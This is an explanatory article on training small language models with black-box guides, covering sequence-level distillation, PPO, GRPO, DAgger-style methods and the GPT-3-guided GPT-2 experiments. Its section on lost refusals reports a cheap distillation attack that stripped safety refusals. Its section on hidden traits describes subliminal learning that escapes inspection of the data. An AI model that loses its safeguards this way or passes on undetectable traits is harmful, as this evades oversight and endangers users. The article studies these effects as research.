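# Using a black-box language model to guide the training of a smaller model

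## How one language model can help to train another

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws the next token from those probabilities and appends it to the text. The strongest models are large and expensive to run. Someone who needs only one task done well, such as summarising posts or solving school mathematics, may prefer a small model. A common way to improve a small model is to train it with the help of a large one.

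Researchers usually call this practice knowledge distillation, and call the two models the teacher and the student. "Teacher" suggests that the student only imitates. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader word *guide* for an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3 helped to train its older and smaller GPT-2. A guide can write text for the student to imitate, write half of a text and leave the other half to the student, or help to judge how good the student's own text is.

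### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Suppose a model must continue the text "The film was" to make a favourable review. A sentiment classifier (a program that rates how positive a text is) scores the finished review between 0 and 1. The model writes "slow", then "but", then "moving", then a marker that ends the text, and the classifier gives the review 0.8.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this in the standard way, as a chain of decisions. The *state* $s$ is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the *action* $a$ is the next token. Taking an action appends that token to the state, with no randomness. The *reward* is zero at every step until the end marker, when the whole text receives its score. So the 0.8 arrives after the last token and doesn't show whether "slow" helped or hurt.

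A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A language model is exactly such a rule. The probability that it writes a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities along the way:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward over the prompts of interest.

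Chang and colleagues built their method on the fact that a trainer can cut a text back to any earlier point, such as "The film was" in a review, and have any model continue from there as often as needed. Most settings for reinforcement learning don't allow this. For example, a robot that has dropped a cup can't return to the moment before.

Three quantities measure how well things stand partway through a text. Write $R$ for the final reward.

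- The *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of $R$ if policy $\pi$ writes everything from state $s$ onwards.
- The *Q-value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average of $R$ if the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ writes everything after it.
- The *advantage* is the difference, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. It measures how much better token $a$ is than the policy's average choice at that point.

Invented numbers for the review make this concrete. Say that after "The film was" the student ever writes only three tokens.

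| Next token | Student's probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.46 |
| slow | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| long | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.24 |

The value of the state is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probabilities: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. Subtracting 0.44 from each Q-value gives the last column.

All three quantities depend on the policy as well as the text. The Q-value of "slow" is only 0.4 because this student tends to follow the word with complaints. A stronger model might usually follow it with "but deeply moving" and average 0.8. Whether "slow" was a poor choice can therefore depend on which model finishes the sentence, so a trainer who uses a guide has to decide which model's endings to use when estimating the word's value.

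### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

*Supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, trains a model on finished examples. Given the example "The film was great fun", it raises the probability of "great" after "The film was", and then the probability of "fun" after "The film was great". Formally it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

over the example texts. The method is also known as behaviour cloning. It is cheap and stable, and it needs no reward. But the training measures likelihood, while the user cares about something else, such as how favourable the review is; Chang and colleagues call this a metric mismatch. The examples also come from another writer. At each position the student sees a tidy beginning that someone else produced, whereas in use it must carry on from its own earlier tokens, mistakes included.

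In *reinforcement learning*, the student writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. Training is *on-policy* when it uses answers that the student itself has just produced. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), fine-tuning on examples adjusts the model token by token towards one specific response, while learning from scored responses teaches it what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid. Reinforcement learning takes more computation and risks over-optimization. If the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, the student may learn to raise the reward without improving the text. The student must also be able to write a good answer some of the time, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce.

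*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is a widely used algorithm for this, and its main device is a limit on how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

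where "clip" forces $\rho$ into the stated range. Chang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. With that setting, the token "great", which started at probability 0.2 with a positive advantage, gets no further push from the batch once it has passed 0.24. The push against "long", which started at 0.3, ends when its probability drops below 0.24. To estimate the advantages, PPO trains a second copy of the language model, the value model or critic, to predict the final reward from each point in the text. Every token then gets its own advantage.

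That second copy is typically as large as the model in training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and Han and Hu point out that the value of a half-written text is often hard to estimate. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not need the second copy. The student writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a right answer to a mathematics problem earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

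The comparison is uninformative when all the attempts succeed or all of them fail. Every advantage is then zero, and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the rewards give no direction in which to change the model. This matters little on easy problems, but it means the student learns nothing from more practice on problems beyond its reach, so those are an obvious place for a guide to help.

### Black-box and white-box access

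How a guide can help depends on what the trainer can access. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) make the usual distinction between *white-box* access, where the trainer can read the guide's internal probabilities or hidden states, and *black-box* access, where the trainer can only send prompts and read the text that comes back.

A white-box guide gives the student much more information than a black-box guide. Asked to continue "The film was", a white-box guide gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.6 for "great", 0.2 for "slow", and so on down to words that make no sense there. The student can learn to match the whole list. A black-box guide gives only one continuation, and even a rough estimate of the probabilities of the most likely tokens would take many queries for a single position in a single text. Song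 and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, similarly rank what a guide can supply. A written answer is one example, a judgement rates the one response the student gave, and token probabilities also rate the alternatives the student did not choose.

White-box methods require the trainer to run the guide on every text used to compare the two models. The standard methods also require both models to split text into the same tokens. If one model treats "moving" as a single token and the other splits it into "mov" and "ing", their lists of probabilities cannot be compared directly. Black-box methods avoid this problem because the models exchange plain text, which each can split into its own tokens.

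People work with black boxes mainly because the strongest models are rarely available in any other form. Their developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an interface that returns text, because a customer who held the weights could run the model without paying for it. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model Doubao-Seed as examples of models whose internal states are inaccessible. *SODA* (2026) notes that such models therefore cannot be used with methods that score a student's text with the guide's probabilities. Some providers' contracts also restrict what customers may train on the returned text.

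### Four uses for a guide

Within these limits, a trainer can use a guide in four main ways, which differ in what the trainer asks the guide for and where the reward, if any, comes from.

| Use | What the trainer asks the guide for | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to copy | A complete answer to each prompt | None needed |
| Beginning or finishing the student's text | The first part of an answer, or the rest of one that the student began | A separate metric, checker or reward model |
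| Solutions inside reinforcement learning | A worked solution, typically to a problem that the student fails | Usually a checker of final answers |
| Help with scoring | Reference answers, criteria or verdicts | The guide's replies, directly or through a scorer trained on them |

The simplest method is to train the student to copy the guide. The trainer collects the guide's answers to a set of prompts and fine-tunes the student on them, which Ye and colleagues describe as the typical black-box method. The trainer can collect all the answers before the student's training begins.

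The guide can begin or finish the student's text because generation can restart from any point. Chang and colleagues call the first part of a text the *roll-in* and the continuation that earns the score the *rollout*. If the guide writes the roll-in "The film was slow but", the student practises from a promising position that it might seldom reach alone. If the student writes the roll-in and the guide completes it, the final score estimates how good the student's opening was when continued by the guide, which is the guide's Q-value from the earlier example. In both cases an outside measure, here the sentiment classifier, supplies the reward.

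Reinforcement learning can also use a guide's complete solutions. When all eight of a student's attempts at a problem fail, adding a correct ninth answer from the guide provides a successful answer to reinforce over the others. This complicates the standard update, which assumes that the student wrote the answers it learns from, because the guide's answer came from a different policy.

When no checker exists, as in open-ended conversation, the guide can help build the reward. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), such a reward must recover useful guidance from the guide's text alone and apply to answers that the current student has just written. Ye and colleagues train a second model to tell the guide's answers from the student's, and reward the student when this model scores the student's answer as more like the guide's. Song and Zheng describe another method,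 which compares answers from the guide and the student, derives explicit criteria for the prompt, and rewards the student for meeting them.

These uses are easy to combine. Ye and colleagues, for instance, fine-tune the student on the guide's answers for one pass through the data before they start scoring, and their student did worse when they skipped this step.

### Two questions for the evidence

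There is good reason to expect that a student trained only to copy its guide will be no better than the guide, since a student that fitted its training examples perfectly would write just as the guide does. This argument is weaker when the student is trained with a reward that does not depend on the guide, because the student can then learn from answers the guide would never have given. Experiments are needed to show how far real students surpass their guides, and on what kinds of task.

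It is also unclear what makes a guide useful to a given student, but it may not be strength alone. Song and Zheng cite scaling experiments in which better teachers helped a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher could make the student worse. Chang and colleagues' guides included one weaker than the students it helped to train. They left open what would make a good guide for general reasoning in text.

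## Training the student to copy the guide's answers

Fine-tuning a student on a guide's answers is called *sequence-level distillation*. Kim and Rush (2016) developed it in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* to shrink machine translation systems.

1. The trainer collects prompts of the kind that the student will face in use.
2. The guide answers each prompt. The trainer usually throws out answers that break off early, repeat themselves or fail a check.
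3. The trainer fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer.

The third step approximates a more ambitious aim, which is to make the student exactly as likely as the guide to give each possible answer. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, set out the derivation. Write $g(y \mid x)$ for the guide's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the student's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, is

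$$\sum_y g(y \mid x)\,\big[\log g(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Training the student doesn't change the guide, so the first term is a constant and drops out. The second term is still impossible to compute, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. But it is an average over the guide's answers, so a trainer can estimate it from a sample of them:

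$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $y_i$ is the guide's answer to prompt $x_i$. This is the ordinary SFT loss, with the guide as the author of the examples.

The estimate is rough when the data contain only one answer per prompt. Kim and Rush used the most probable translation they could find for each sentence, and for German and English that translation had, on average, only 1.3% of the guide's total probability. Their best student still ran ten times faster than its guide and translated almost as well.

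Training on a single answer can also move the student away from the guide. Suppose that after "The film was" the guide writes "slow" with probability 0.2 and the student with probability 0.5. If the one answer in the data begins with "slow", training raises the student's probability further above the guide's. Yan and colleagues call this a misleading gradient. More answers to the same prompt would correct it, since most would begin with another word. A related weakness, described in *SODA*, is that the student sees only good answers. If it tends to invent film titles, nothing in the data identifies that habit as a mistake.

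### How slips compound

When the student is used, it must continue its own text, so the length of an answer matters. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, independently of the other tokens, its chance of making no mistakes in 100 tokens is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

When the student makes a mistake partway through an answer, what it has written so far may no longer match the beginning of any of the guide's texts. Training on those texts doesn't ensure that the student will continue well from there, so further mistakes become more likely.

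Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learn to play video games by copying an expert. They showed that the guarantee for such a learner worsens with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

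$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, here tokens. $J$ is the expected total cost of a policy when each step costs between 0 and 1, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The slip rate $\varepsilon$ is the average probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice in the states that the expert visits.

The bound contains $T^2$ because the learner leaves the expert's path an average of $T\varepsilon$ times over $T$ steps along it, and each departure can spoil at most $T$ steps. With a slip rate of 1 in 10,000, the extra cost is at most 1 for a text of 100 tokens and at most 100 for a text of 1,000. With a slip rate of 1%, the formula gives 100 for a text of 100 tokens, which is the maximum possible for that length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore bounds the extra cost by about the smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$.

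Some problems do show quadratic growth, as Ross and colleagues note, but errors often compound less in ordinary text. The classic analysis assumes an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, while a good writer could continue a review in many ways. A clumsy opening sentence needn't ruin the next one either. A long calculation is closer to the worst case, since one wrong sign can carry through to the final answer.

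Yan and colleagues found signs of drift in long mathematical answers. They trained a student on 50,000 of the guide's solutions, then had it solve the same problems, limiting each answer to 1.5 times the length of the guide's solution. The longer the guide's solution, the more often the student hit the limit. So the student departed from the guide even on problems it had trained on. Hitting the limit is only a crude sign of error, because a wordy solution might have reached the right answer if allowed to continue.

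As a remedy, Ross and colleagues let the learner act and asked the expert what it would do in the states the learner reached. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the extra loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. Plain copying can't achieve this, because the trainer collects the guide's answers without reference to the student's mistakes.

### Early copies of chat models

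In *Alpaca*, published in March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University showed how cheap copying had become. They started from LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with 175 human-written instructions and answers to produce more of the same kind, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

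Five of the authors then compared answers from Alpaca and its guide without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the guide won 89. The result surprised them, and they warned that their evaluation was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca often made false statements, even compared with its guide. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the city had stopped being the capital decades earlier.

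In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copies were as capable as they appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, ranging from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The main dataset consisted of ChatGPT answers that were already public, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

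About 70 paid raters compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on the broad set of ChatGPT answers left accuracy flat or lowered it on three automatic tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), Natural Questions (factual questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Adding more of these answers didn't help.

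The raters had mostly been rewarding style. In one example, a user asked how one type of reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was wrong throughout. A rater without expert knowledge could easily miss the difference. Alpaca's near-tie with its guide came from the same kind of comparison.

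Gudibande and colleagues attributed the failure to the small amount of imitation data. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text, and their imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of that text. Using a larger base model improved the scores far more than adding imitation data did.

Copying did work on a narrow target. The team prompted ChatGPT to write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained the student only on those. Its accuracy on that benchmark was well above the base model's and close to ChatGPT's. So copying can transfer a narrow skill, but the study shows that a modest, mixed collection of chat answers mainly transfers a way of writing, which raters can mistake for ability.

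### Copying the working as well as the answer

Copying gave much better results once guides began to write out long solutions. A *reasoning trace* is the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a guide to write such traces. The company first trained R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers and use of the required format. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Further training produced R1, whose traces are easier to read.

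DeepSeek then fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's output. A summary of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, another version of the same work, puts the dataset at 800,000 samples. It reports that the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's general chat model GPT-4o. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the students also did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. The students with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks.

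A plausible reason is that a trace breaks a hard problem into steps that a small model can learn to take. A bare answer such as "204" gives the model only a number to imitate. *The Distillation Game* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of data, using Llama-3.2-3B as the student and testing it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH benchmark.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
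|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions with final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The gain on the easier test is very large, but probably not all of it is new mathematical skill. A student trained only on final answers learns to reply at once. Training on traces teaches a student to write out its working, which may let it use some mathematical ability it already had. On MATH, traces added only one to five points over final answers alone.

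In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud reported training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a student with 4 billion parameters, to copy answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They tested different numbers of answers and different sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the guide's choices more varied.

| Training data from the guide | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
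| 50,000 answers at temperature 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 answers at temperature 1.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| 100,000 answers at temperature 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| Full recipe, 448,000 samples in several subjects | 88.5 | 83.3 |

The first four rows need only the guide's text. The full recipe also uses the guide's probabilities for the tokens in its own answers, to pick out sentences to which the guide assigns a much higher probability than the student does. Some commercial interfaces supply these probabilities, but a strict black box does not. Without them, training on 50,000 text answers still brought the student most of the way to the final score.

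The student learned more from more varied answers, even though they were harder to fit and kept its training loss higher. Doubling the number of answers helped much less. Yan and colleagues conclude that the student's capacity to absorb varied solutions had become the bottleneck. The differences between neighbouring rows call for some caution, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and each is worth more than three percentage points.

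These results are broadly consistent with the 2023 findings of Gudibande and colleagues that copying works on a narrow target and that a better base model matters more than extra imitation data. The reasoning students trained on large amounts of data in a few subjects, and the Qwen model of 2025 was a far stronger starting point than LLaMA. Contest mathematics also depends less on stored facts than Natural Questions does. The new results show that copying can transfer a method of working, but they give no reason to expect a small model to pick up a large model's general knowledge from its answers.

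### Copied errors and lost refusals

The loss gives the guide's mistakes the same weight as its correct statements. In mathematics and programming, the trainer can discard solutions with a wrong final answer or code that fails its tests. Open conversation has no such check, so errors stay in the data. The student may also make new errors, as Alpaca did, when it copies the form of a confident answer without the knowledge behind it. The student also copies the guide's style. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because its guide, text-davinci-003, wrote short answers.

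Safety behaviour is harder to copy than style because it appears only on certain prompts. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models' answers to harmless questions contain few refusals or none. Jahan and Sun (2025) studied this case in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of its harmless answers. The attack cost about $12 in total.

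They then tried 50 handwritten harmful prompts on subjects such as self-harm and drug misuse. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, compared with 66% for the guide and 46% for LLaMA-3, the model the student was fine-tuned from.

The guide was itself a poor example of safe behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about copying a model that nearly always refuses. The comparison also doesn't establish the cause, since fine-tuning on harmless medical answers from any source might have weakened LLaMA-3's refusals to a similar degree. Whatever the cause, a student needs its own safety tests after copying, and a guide's good safety record can't replace them.

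### Hidden traits

A student can pick up a preference from its guide through data that have nothing to do with that preference, so reading the data carefully won't always catch unwanted habits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a guide to love a certain animal and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it, among other things, for its favourite animal. A control student trained on lists from the same model without the instruction.

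The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and was sometimes very large. When the hidden preference was for Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. Training on the number lists also made Qwen less likely to refuse questions about politicians. Inspecting the lists would not have helped to detect the preference, because a simple classifier did barely better than chance at telling one guide's lists from the control lists.

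The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Even in Qwen, it reversed for some animals. For example, students trained on numbers from a model that preferred elephants named elephants less often than the control did. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers.

The most important limit for black-box guides is that guide and student seem to need the same starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a test with Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different developer. Each model trained on number lists that carried the other's hidden preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Whichever model was the guide, no preference rose by more than 1.3 percentage points in the student, and several fell. For example, Qwen named tigers 8.4% of the time before training on lists from an OLMo guide that preferred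 tigers, and 2.6% afterward.

The effect also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the size of the added set. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the conversation's opening instructions. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its replies when the test used the same opening instructions as its training. Without them, it did so in 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%.

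Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether the LoRA explanation covers those cases. Researchers also can't rerun the main GPT-4.1 experiments, because OpenAI has withdrawn the service those experiments used.

On this evidence, hidden signals in number lists pose little risk to someone who trains a small open model on answers from an unrelated commercial one. The risk is greater for a developer that copies one of its own models into another with the same starting weights. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models and copying between different models to future work. It also cites a separate study in which hidden traits passed to a student through the choice of training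 examples.

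## Letting the guide begin or finish the student's text

One remedy for the compounding mistakes of plain copying is to ask the expert for advice in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues called their algorithm for this DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It starts with ordinary copying. After each round of the learner's attempts, the trainer adds the expert's advice to all the earlier data and trains the learner again. Ross and colleagues used it to teach programs to steer in a kart-racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. In a language-model version, the student would write a review, and the guide would supply the word it would have written next at each point.

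DAgger treats every departure from the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner graded only on agreement with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

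Their own algorithm, AggreVaTe ("aggregate values to imitate"), accounts for each action's consequences. The learner begins the task, and the trainer interrupts it at a random moment and tries an action. The expert then finishes the task, and the trainer records the total cost from the interruption to the end. From many such records, the learner comes to prefer actions after which the expert does well. AggreVaTe therefore trains the learner on the expert's Q-values.

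Those values can be too optimistic for a weaker learner. Ross and Bagnell imagine two roads to the same goal, a short, narrow one between cliffs and a longer, safe one. An expert who can drive the narrow road finishes sooner that way, so that road gets the better values, but a learner that can't steer precisely enough will eventually fall. They call such scenarios pathological, but a gap in ability is normal when a very large language model guides a small one.

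### When the expert is poor

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, turned AggreVaTe into a method that adjusts a neural network by small gradient steps, and tested it on simulated robots and a parsing task. When the expert was imperfect, the learner could do better than the expert, because it doesn't have to repeat the expert's choices. If the records show that another action would have led to a better result, the learner can take that action.

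Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) had already asked, in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, whether even a bad expert can be useful. (Kai-Wei Chang led that work, not the Jonathan Chang who led the GPT-3 experiment.) In their algorithm, LOLS ("locally optimal learning to search"), the learner always begins. The trainer stops it at some point and tries every available next action. A coin flip decides whether the expert or the learner finishes from there.

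The experiment compared this arrangement with the alternatives on dependency parsing, the task of working out which other word in a sentence each word depends on. It used three experts. The first always made the best available choice, the second did so only when the choice was obvious and otherwise picked any legal move, and the third always picked legal moves arbitrarily. The scores are the percentages of words that the trained parser attached correctly.

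| Who begins | Who finishes | Best expert | Mediocre expert | Arbitrary expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Expert | Coin flip | 89.7 | 87.2 | 65.4 |
| Expert | Learner | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Learner | Expert | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Learner | Coin flip | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learner | Learner | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

When the learner began and a coin flip decided whether the learner or the expert finished, replacing the best expert with an arbitrary one lowered the score by only about one point. When the expert always finished, the same replacement lowered it by 15 points. The expert isn't used in the bottom row, so the small differences there give an idea of the noise.

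Letting the expert begin gave the worse result in eight of the nine comparisons. Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues attribute this to the learner never practising how to repair its own openings, which is also the weakness of plain copying. The same problem could affect any method in which a guide writes the opening, including one in the 2023 work on language models.

### Five ways to divide a review

Chang and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models in 2023 under the name *reinforcement learning with guided feedback*. Each round of training follows the same procedure:

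1. One model writes the roll-in.
2. The trainer picks a point in that text and discards everything after it.
3. One model, which may be a different one, writes the rollout from that point.
4. The reward function scores the finished text, and the trainer uses the score to update the student with PPO's clipped rule.

The algorithms differ in which model does the writing at steps 1 and 3.

| Algorithm | Who writes the opening | Who writes the ending |
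|---|---|---|
| PPO | Student | Student |
| PPO++ | Sometimes the guide, otherwise the student | Student |
| AggreVaTeD | Mainly the student | Guide |
| LOLS | Student | Both, with their signals blended |
| D2LOLS | As in AggreVaTeD, later as in PPO++ | Guide, later the student |

In the earlier example, the prompt is "The film was" and a sentiment classifier supplies the reward. In plain PPO, the student writes the whole of each review it trains on. If it mostly writes complaints, it has few chances to learn how a positive review might continue.

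In PPO++, the guide might continue "The film was" with "slow but deeply moving", and the trainer might cut this after "but". The student then continues from "The film was slow but". It may write "never dull" and receive a score of 0.8, or "not in a good way" and receive 0.1. PPO makes the words of the better ending more likely. The student gets no credit for the guide's promising start, because the value model already predicts the expected score from that point, and the advantage measures only the difference between the actual score and that prediction.

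PPO++ avoids much of the trouble that expert openings caused in the parsing experiments. The guide begins only a fraction of the texts, so the student still practises from its own openings the rest of the time. The student also learns from every token in its ending, including those that follow a clumsy phrase, whereas the parser in LOLS learned only from the one choice it made where the trainer stopped it.

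AggreVaTeD reverses the roles, so the student begins the text, for example with "The film was slow", and the guide finishes it. The value model learns from these completions to predict the score the text would get if the guide took over at any given point. Training then makes the student more likely to choose tokens whose predicted score is higher than the average for tokens the guide would choose.

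Continuing the earlier invented example, suppose the guide's Q-values for "great", "slow" and "long" after "The film was" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and its probabilities of writing them are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The guide's average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.78. Subtracting this average from each Q-value gives the middle column below, beside the student's advantages from before.

| Next token | Advantage if the student finishes | Advantage if the guide finishes | LOLS blend |
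|---|---|---|---|
| great | +0.46 | +0.12 | +0.39 |
| slow | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| long | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.27 |

PPO would make "slow" slightly less likely, while AggreVaTeD would make it slightly more likely. AggreVaTeD encourages an opening that the guide can finish well, even though the student will have to finish the review alone.

LOLS in its language-model form adds the two advantages together:

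$$\alpha\, A^{\text{student}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, A^{\text{guide}}(s,a)$$

The last column uses $\alpha = 0.8$, the setting for film reviews. The original LOLS tried every possible next action. This is practical for a parser with three moves but not for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the language-model version uses learned value estimates.

When the two signals disagree, as they do for "slow", blending them produces a compromise update that may not be an improvement by either standard. The guarantee for LOLS depends on such conflicts being small. D2LOLS, for "direct and differentiable LOLS", instead uses the signals one after the other, running AggreVaTeD for a fixed period and PPO++ for the rest of training. With the published settings for film reviews, it switches after 20 of 100 updates. The student first learns to write openings from which the guide could do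 well, and then learns to finish texts by itself.

### GPT-3 as a guide for GPT-2

The first version of the paper, from June 2023, tests these methods with GPT-3 as the guide. The student is given the beginning of a real review from the film website IMDB and continues it, and a classifier trained on IMDB reviews scores how positive the text is. GPT-2 scored 0.484 before any training on the task, and GPT-3 scored 0.77.

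A parallel experiment used a much weaker guide, a GPT-2 that the team had fine-tuned on reviews. This guide scored 0.552, and plain PPO, which has no guide, reached 0.737.

| | Fine-tuned GPT-2 as guide | GPT-3 as guide |
|---|---|---|
| The guide's own score | 0.552 | 0.77 |
| Student after PPO++ | 0.887 | 0.867 |
| Student after AggreVaTeD | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| Student after LOLS | 0.887 | 0.867 |
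| Student after D2LOLS | 0.896 | 0.879 |

With three of the four methods, GPT-2 scored well above GPT-3. Chang and colleagues write that it also beat GPT-3 with the fourth, AggreVaTeD, but their table shows it slightly below, at 0.761 against 0.77.

GPT-3's own reviews scored 0.218 higher than the weaker guide's, but with every method, the student guided by GPT-3 scored about 0.02 lower than the one guided by the weaker model. This was true even of AggreVaTeD, which rates each opening by how well the guide can complete it.

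One explanation is that the classifier supplies the standard of quality in PPO++, so the guide only has to provide openings that the student wouldn't often write and that can lead to a good review. A weaker model may do that as well as a stronger one. The weaker guide had also trained on positive reviews from the same collection, which may have made its openings more suitable for the student to practice on.

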